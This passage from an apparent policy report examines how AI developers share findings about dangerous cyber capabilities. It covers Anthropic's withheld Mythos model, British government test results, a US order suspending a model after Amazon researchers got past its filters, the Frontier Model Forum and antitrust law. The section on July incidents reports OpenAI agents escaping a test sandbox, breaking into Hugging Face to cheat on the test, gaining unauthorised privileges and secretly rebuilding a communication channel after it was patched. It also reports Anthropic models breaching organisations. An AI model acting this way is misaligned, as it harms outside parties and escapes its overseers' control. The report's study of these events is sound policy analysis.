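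The remaining dispute is mostly about who decides what companies disclose. Bowen and colleagues want governments to require disclosure to approved bodies and to get access to the models without safeguards. The industry's guidance is voluntary and lets each company judge when a result is too sensitive. An outside institute that saw the full results would be better placed to judge, because it has no commercial lead to protect.

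## Cyber thresholds announced in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at hacking and published a long account of what it could do. Anthropic did not make the model generally available, unlike the models that prompted the biological warnings of 2025. British government testers then measured how close other developers were to matching it.

### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

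On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic said in the system card that it decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities.

The card ran to 244 pages, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it was Anthropic's first for a model the company was not releasing commercially. Together with a separate technical account, it gave rivals the test results, the evaluation methods and a description of how the model found, reproduced and patched flaws. Anthropic withheld the model and the elicitation tools it had built to help its partners find flaws faster. In June, Anthropic offered those tools to trusted security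 teams on request (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic also explained that the skill came from coding ability, since a model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find weaknesses in it. Rivals could conclude that they needed only a better coding model, which they were already trying to build, and no special research on hacking.

According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Axios and others had reported on the model's alarming capabilities before the launch. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic therefore gave up less by withholding it than it would have by cancelling a planned product.

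### Competitors among the first users

Anthropic gave early access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software before other models caught up. It named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

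Several of these partners were also competitors, though OpenAI was not a named partner. Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude, and Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple also build AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services.

Anthropic chose partners that had software to repair, and it included competitors because they maintain software that billions of people use. The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening had instead decided whom to tell by asking who could repeat their experiment. Anthropic's partners could run the model on their own code and judge how good it was, which gave them stronger evidence than a press release that such a model is feasible. They did not receive a copy of the model or learn how Anthropic had trained it.

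### What the British tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview and published its own results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025.

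AISI also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

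In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Reported | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

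Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, chance would still produce a difference as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it had improved. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview scored equally, which shows only that they were roughly comparable.

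The simulated networks were also easy targets because no staff were trying to stop the attack, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How far behind the open models were

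Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their leading models, so anyone can download and modify them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of these performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower figure comes from short tasks that each test one skill. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from the simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than these results suggest. CAISI, the American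 government's testing centre, put GLM-5.2's overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI did not predict this, because it compared open models with the state of the art only up to February, before the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

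An open-weight developer has fewer ways to act on a warning, because users can often undo its safety training and it can't monitor or ban someone who runs a private copy. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of the open models. The developer's most reliable precaution would be to withhold the weights, but its product would then lose the openness that distinguishes it.

Other things besides an announcement can also help a rival catch up. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that Graphistry, a security company, suggested Z.ai may have built GLM-5.2 through "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the claim remains unproven. If it is true, Z.ai gained far more from its competitors' products than it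 could have from their warnings.

### What rivals did next

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer requests from people working on cyber defence. It also opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this "a direct response" to Glasswing.

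In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source familiar with the model told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). The ordinary version of GPT-5.5, which had more safeguards, was publicly available.

OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before it could have read Anthropic's system card, so it probably did not learn from the card that such a model was possible and then build one. Developing a leading model takes months, and AISI dates the jumps by both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to April, so at most about three weeks separated them. In its announcement of 14 April, OpenAI also mentioned that it was preparing for more capable models over the next few months.

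The trusted-access programme was not new either, since OpenAI had launched it in February (Willison 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). General progress explains the rest fairly well. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy. Every leading developer was working on both. In February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

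Showing that the announcement caused a rival's success would require dated records of the rival changing its plans after 7 April, or a similar company that never heard the news. No such company exists, because the announcement was public. It is also hard to show that the warning made OpenAI more careful, since the company was already vetting defenders in February.

Anthropic's announcement could more plausibly have affected how OpenAI released its models, since a company can bring forward a launch or expand an access programme within a week. If that happened, the result was mixed. OpenAI gave a weaker but less restricted model to many more people than Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing, which helped more defenders but also gave OpenAI more users to monitor for misuse.

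Developers further behind may have learned more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. A company that had planned around the trend now knew that a faster jump was possible, but not how to make one.

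### What defenders found and fixed

By June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed. It described checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck, because people could not keep up with the number of flaws the model found.

Epoch AI also found a rise in the number of serious flaws publicly disclosed by 21 large organisations, which was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of its security testing in under three weeks. These gains came from access to the models and money to run them. A warning alone would have given the partners a reason to look for flaws but no better means of finding them.

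It is unclear how much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview's skill. Companies may have searched for flaws far more once Anthropic was paying, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The programme's maintainers were also unusually well prepared to use the results. Smaller software projects often have few people to check a report, let alone write a patch.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and health care. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access through its security products and a $35 million fund for open-source software. The same month, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited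 window"*, the letter warned that there might be only months left to prepare and called on companies to share intelligence about threats and tested ways of responding.

By then the competitors were warning the public in a joint letter. Such a letter reveals little about any one company's lead, so it avoids some of the danger described in the race models. It also gives a rival's testers much less useful information than a system card does.

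### The charge that the warning was marketing

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, since a company that describes its product as too dangerous to sell gets publicity and appears to be ahead of its rivals. Critics also noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks but launched without causing a catastrophe.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave the sceptics some of their best evidence. Their code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and they had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase the model.

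Epoch AI's reply depends on the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview may have improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. It was much better than they were at turning a known flaw into a working attack. The comparison with GPT-5.5 was also partly a confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a stronger one.

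Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's index rely on figures that developers published about their own models. But the result also draws on simulations by AISI, which has no product to sell. These independent tests make it hard to argue that Anthropic made up the capability.

Anthropic's motives remain unclear. A warning can be true and still help to sell a product, and Anthropic had much to gain from looking strong. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's product page for a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists cybersecurity scores in the same table as scores for office work and computer use. On one hacking test, it lists 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, although a note says that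 each company's score comes from different tasks.

A ranking like this could encourage companies to compete over dangerous capabilities. It also weakens later warnings, because competitors have to decide whether a high score is a reason for caution or an advertisement. But unlike the Americans who heard Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, Anthropic's competitors could consult results from an outside tester, AISI, which published them within weeks of the announcement.

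### The American government steps in

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. It said it had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, which may explain the quick change, but it did not say what had made the safeguards sufficient.

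On the evening of 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which restrict giving sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

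The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, both a Glasswing partner and a competitor, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

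Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account is not neutral, but outsiders could test its main technical claim because the other models were available.

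On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter stopped Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, wrote that the government had acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

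Until then, developers had mostly disclosed findings about their own models. Here one company found a weakness in another's safeguards, and the finding led to government action three days after the launch. The two companies had no agreed way of judging how serious it was. Afterwards Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed to score each method of getting past a model's safeguards on four points:

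- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

The first of these resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on it. Competitors could use a shared scale to tell each other how urgent a finding is without first sending the method, provided the recipient trusts the sender's score.

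Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and to report serious bypasses quickly. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to show the government its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July. It also argues that countries have a strong incentive to build their own models when they see Washington cut off access to leading ones. The June order may therefore have been a stronger signal to foreign governments of the technology's value than Anthropic's announcement.

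Anthropic had said publicly that the underlying model was dangerous, which made it easier for officials to treat a minor bypass as an emergency. A developer that saw this might describe its next finding more vaguely, or tell only the government.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the June episode as a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went along. Hersman proposes a permanent centre where the government and AI companies could share classified information about threats with each other. She is most concerned about biology, where they have no established channel for sharing such information and much of what they would need to discuss is secret. The centre would help a company judge its own finding, but if the American government ran it, it could not easily pass a warning to a Chinese developer.

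### A finding that arrived as a break-in

In July, other AI companies learned about a dangerous capability in OpenAI's models because the models attacked one of them. During an internal cybersecurity test, the models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

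Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI could not choose the audience or the level of detail in advance. The incident was also more convincing than a test score. AISI's simulations had left open whether models could succeed outside a laboratory, but here models had compromised a real company's systems, which was about as strong as evidence that such attacks were feasible could be.

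The warning was also useful because any company running similar tests could check whether its models were properly contained. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The news from OpenAI may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, but the nine-day gap does not prove it, just as the timing of GPT-5.5 does not prove that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

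OpenAI had also missed an earlier warning inside the company, so it could not alert anyone else. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack. OpenAI discovered this when the coordination caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, and they later used it during the attack.

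### OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High in its safety policy. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had also paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

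Competitors learned from OpenAI's August statement that it was worried, and more than three weeks later they learned from its September statement how it had resolved the question. This was easier to follow than Google's handling of Deep Think, though competitors still had to remember that the August statement expressed doubt and did not report a result.

The two companies also differed in how much time they gave defenders. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for two months before the public could use a restricted model of the same class. OpenAI began its wider release of Astra two days after the designation. By September, however, OpenAI had been working with vetted defenders for months, and many of the most important software companies had already used Mythos. The Astra announcement also revealed less about what was feasible than Anthropic's had in April, because rivals already knew that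 models could carry out long attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI now control access in much the same way, giving vetted users the full cyber capabilities and everyone else a model with filters. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did, so more defenders should be able to afford it. The arrangement works only while the developer controls access to the model. A company that publishes its model's weights could agree with the same warnings but would have no way to give the dangerous capability only to defenders.

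## The Frontier Model Forum agreement between competing companies

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cyber findings publicly, so other developers could learn of them that way. Both companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share certain safety information privately, including information about dangerous capabilities. The Forum has published an outline of the rules but very little about what the companies have told each other.

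### What the members agreed

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since its launch in July 2023, its task has been to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could tell one another and what legal protection they would need. It also tried out briefings on work that members had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's threat reports.

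The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. Members can share who may be responsible and how they went about it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, or acting without human control. A dangerous-capability finding belongs here.

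Sharing is voluntary. A member with a finding may tell the others, but it has no duty to.

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. They include designing tests, strengthening safeguards, detecting misuse and planning for incidents. A member that learns of a rival's biological finding may therefore use it to test its own model, but not to plan a more capable one.

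That limit would be hard to enforce. A research manager who knows that a rival has reached a capability cannot forget it when choosing the next project, and the rival would have trouble proving that the knowledge made a difference. The brief mentions no penalty for misuse. Companies may also use shared information to generate artificial training data that fixes known safety gaps, so it can legitimately affect how they train their models. The restriction probably works better for a file of jailbreaks, which a company can keep with its safety team, than for the knowledge that a capability is possible.

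### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the channel to write guidance on how models should respond to requests about biology or hacking that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing the responses. The May brief added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any.

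According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation of their models.

All these examples concern ways of protecting a model, not findings that a model has become dangerous. Members may well have shared such findings too, since the February update claimed success for the covered information in general. The Forum's director also told Congress in June that the private channel carries information about capabilities (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But outsiders cannot learn whether any member has told the others about a crossed threshold before announcing it, how much detail it gave, what the recipients did next, or whether a member kept a finding to itself. So the one working agreement between rival developers provides almost no public evidence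 on whether such warnings make developers more careful.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a public list of findings would reveal which dangerous capabilities are feasible, and the private channel is supposed to contain that information. The Forum could still publish yearly counts of the findings members shared and the cases in which a recipient changed its tests or safeguards. With only six members, people might guess which company made a particular finding, but delaying publication by a year would make the guess less useful.

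Events in July 2026 show why such a record would help. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI learned from a service outage on 4 July that its agents had gained administrative privileges on internal systems, about a week before the agents attacked Hugging Face. After the attack, Anthropic checked its own models and found similar break-ins, and Meta later did too.

Anthropic and Meta are members of the Forum, and the agreement covers models that act without human control. If OpenAI had warned them privately after the outage, they could have started checking more than two weeks before OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A warning would not have prevented all the harm, because Anthropic's earliest breaches happened in April. Public accounts do not show whether OpenAI gave one.

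Capability findings may also be less surprising to members than to outsiders. Meserole argued in his testimony that the hacking skills of recent models followed a long trend. In early 2025 researchers forecast that leading models would score 87 per cent on a demanding programming benchmark by early 2026. The best models at the start of the year scored about 80 per cent, and Mythos then scored 93. A developer that had followed this trend would have learned little about what was feasible from hearing that a rival had reached a capability first. However, Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks put Mythos about seven months ahead of its trend, so even a well-informed competitor could have learned something about timing.

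### The developers outside the agreement

All six members of the Forum are American companies or belong to one. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company, according to Just Security. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not members either.

The agreement mostly connects companies that already test their models for biological and cyber risks and have large teams working on safeguards. A warning might be more useful to some companies outside it, which may not be testing at all.

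The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies, which it has not named. If SpaceXAI, an American company with a comparable model, took part, it could hear about a finding before the public did. The Forum could also learn whether its legal terms work for companies that did not help write them.

Each new participant would make leaks more likely, and existing members might share less if they trusted the newcomers less. The May brief says that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value when companies fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. The Forum could reduce this problem by sharing information about jailbreaks and attacks with newcomers first and capability findings later. But until newcomers received the capability findings, they would still not know which new dangers to test for.

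The pilot is less likely to reach Chinese developers. Meserole asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. A company that explained its elicitation methods to a foreign developer would have to consider whether it was exporting controlled technology.

### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Suppose two AI companies tell each other what their next models can do and when they will launch. If each learns that the other has nothing better coming before spring, both can spend less on research or charge more, which hurts their customers. Antitrust law tries to prevent this loss of competitive pressure, but people who worry about an AI race want less pressure so that companies have time to test, which could make the race safer.

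Felstead (2026) sets out the legal problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms under the "rule of reason", but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification. One is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a joint promise to stop developing or releasing models looks very much like that.

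Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that the possible harm is far greater and falls mostly on people who never bought their products. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state governments and customers.

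Telling a competitor about a danger is much safer legally than agreeing with that competitor on a delay. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this covered information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output or business plans. Information about jailbreaks and attackers fits that description well. Discussions of model capabilities, release dates and spending on training are more likely to raise concerns.

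The difference could help explain why the Forum's public examples are mostly about jailbreaks, although the danger of spreading hazardous information would also explain it. It also suggests leaving commercial details out of a warning. A competitor can test for a biological capability without knowing the sender's launch date, the model's price or how well it writes code. Omitting those details lowers the sender's legal risk and reveals less about its commercial lead. If the sender also asks the competitor to delay its own launch, the message starts to look like an offer to restrict output.

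### The legal position in 2026

Companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors (American Action Forum, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) extended the comment period to 21 May. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months. The 2025 biological announcements came only weeks apart, so an opinion requested after a finding would usually arrive too late, and a company would need to get approval for the sharing channel in advance.

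On 23 July a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to a summary by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the bill would let companies share information and help one another with certain AI security risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before taking any coordinated action, and the burden would be on them to prove that they had stayed within the law. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

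The summary's examples of covered risks are foreign adversaries stealing, copying or weaponising American models. A company that learned of an attempt to turn its model into a weapon could probably use this protection. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a developer whose tests found a dangerous capability that nobody had tried to misuse yet.

The dispute intensified in September, after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes him as wanting a narrow waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like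 moat-digging", meaning large companies could use the combination to keep out smaller rivals.

Other officials thought existing law already allowed enough cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's Antitrust Division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

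Private plaintiffs do not have to follow the agencies' view. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but it shows that if a company warns a competitor and both then delay their models, a plaintiff could argue that the warning was part of an agreement.

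In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another objected to having officials weigh lost competition against greater safety, because judging safety is outside their expertise and advocates of other social goals could soon ask for the same treatment. At least one was willing to accept an exemption for explicit coordination, to stop smaller exceptions from building up.

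The case for guidance is strong when a company only wants to send a warning, since the law probably allows this already and companies mainly need reassurance. Guidance would do less for a joint delay. Courts may find it persuasive, but it cannot stop a customer or a state from suing. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Companies that obeyed it would be following the law rather than a private agreement. He does not expect Congress to pass such a law soon.

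### Other designs for sharing findings

The Forum leaves each member to decide when to share and what to say. Researchers have proposed arrangements that would settle more of this in advance.

The rule that Shevlane and colleagues sketched, under which developers would report only high thresholds before deployment, also covers alignment problems, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Developers would promptly tell one another about any that were unexpected or important. They would describe how they had trained the model only in general terms, unless a particular training method was causing the problem.

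The different treatment makes sense because news of a powerful new capability may encourage a competitor to catch up, whereas news that a model disobeys its developer gives it little reason to. The July incident involved both kinds of news. OpenAI's agents were pursuing their tests in ways OpenAI had not authorised, which other developers needed to hear about quickly, but their success also showed how capable they were. An early report could have described how the agents left messages for one another and gained privileges, without giving their scores on hacking tests.

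Companies now publish much of what the rule would have them tell each other about capabilities, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. A private report is therefore most useful between the internal finding and the public announcement. This period may last only a few weeks for a model being prepared for release, but it could be much longer for one that a company keeps for its own staff.

In 2024, researchers proposed coordinated disclosure, in which developers would send findings to a coordinator inside the American government. The coordinator would pass the important ones to agencies and companies able to respond, so that they could prepare before the public heard. Developers would have to report some findings and could volunteer others. One advantage is that competitors would need to be told only if they could help. A disadvantage is that the government would learn everything first and might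 want the capability for itself. The plan also needs a clear definition of a reportable capability. If the definition is vague, cautious companies will send the coordinator too many reports, while others will stay silent because they are unsure of their legal protection. In a related 2024 proposal for "responsible reporting", Noam Kolt and colleagues recommended that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

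The scheme that goes furthest is coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 and Felstead summarises. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety standards. This prevents competitors from overtaking a developer that holds back, a danger in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but it works only if every participant stops. The notice also has to contain enough detail for the others to recognise a similar model, so it signals to every participant that the capability is feasible.

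The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge, but also no assurance that others will follow. A formal contract gives that assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend in court, although one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. Notifying competitors, checking that they have stopped and punishing those who have not would make a pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

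An auditor could be useful even without a pause. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems. An evaluator working inside several companies could recommend a new test to all of them after a finding at one. The others would learn that the test was worth running, but not necessarily whose model had prompted it. The companies would have to agree to this first, since evaluators usually promise to keep what they see confidential.

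Hersman's proposed threat fusion centre would handle information that companies lack. A developer may know that its model can help with a step in making a weapon, while intelligence agencies know whether anybody is trying to take that step. The centre would have computers suitable for classified material and staff with security clearances. Companies would use the intelligence to design tests and filters, and would report suspicious users to the government. But classification might prevent a developer from telling competitors what it learned there.

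| Design | Recipient | Trigger | Level of detail | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six member companies | A member chooses to share | The sender decides | None, but recipients may use the information only for safety |
| Rule from Shevlane and colleagues | Other developers | An alignment problem or a high capability threshold | For capabilities, only the threshold until deployment | None |
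| Coordinated disclosure | A government coordinator, then selected agencies and companies | Evidence of a dangerous capability | Evidence that defenders can assess | Agencies analyse the report and prepare defences |
| Coordinated pausing | Other developers | A model fails a test | Enough to identify similar models | Stop work on similar models until they meet safety standards |
| Threat fusion centre | Government and cleared company staff | None, because sharing is continuous | Classified intelligence and data on misuse | None fixed |

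Coordinated pausing is the only one of these designs that requires a competitor to act. Under the others, a warning helps only if the competitor chooses to test or add safeguards, as in the earlier calculation for a close rival. Voluntary action may be enough among the Forum's members, which have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. A required response would matter more for a company that doubted the danger or was about to lose its lead, but such a company is also less likely to agree to one.

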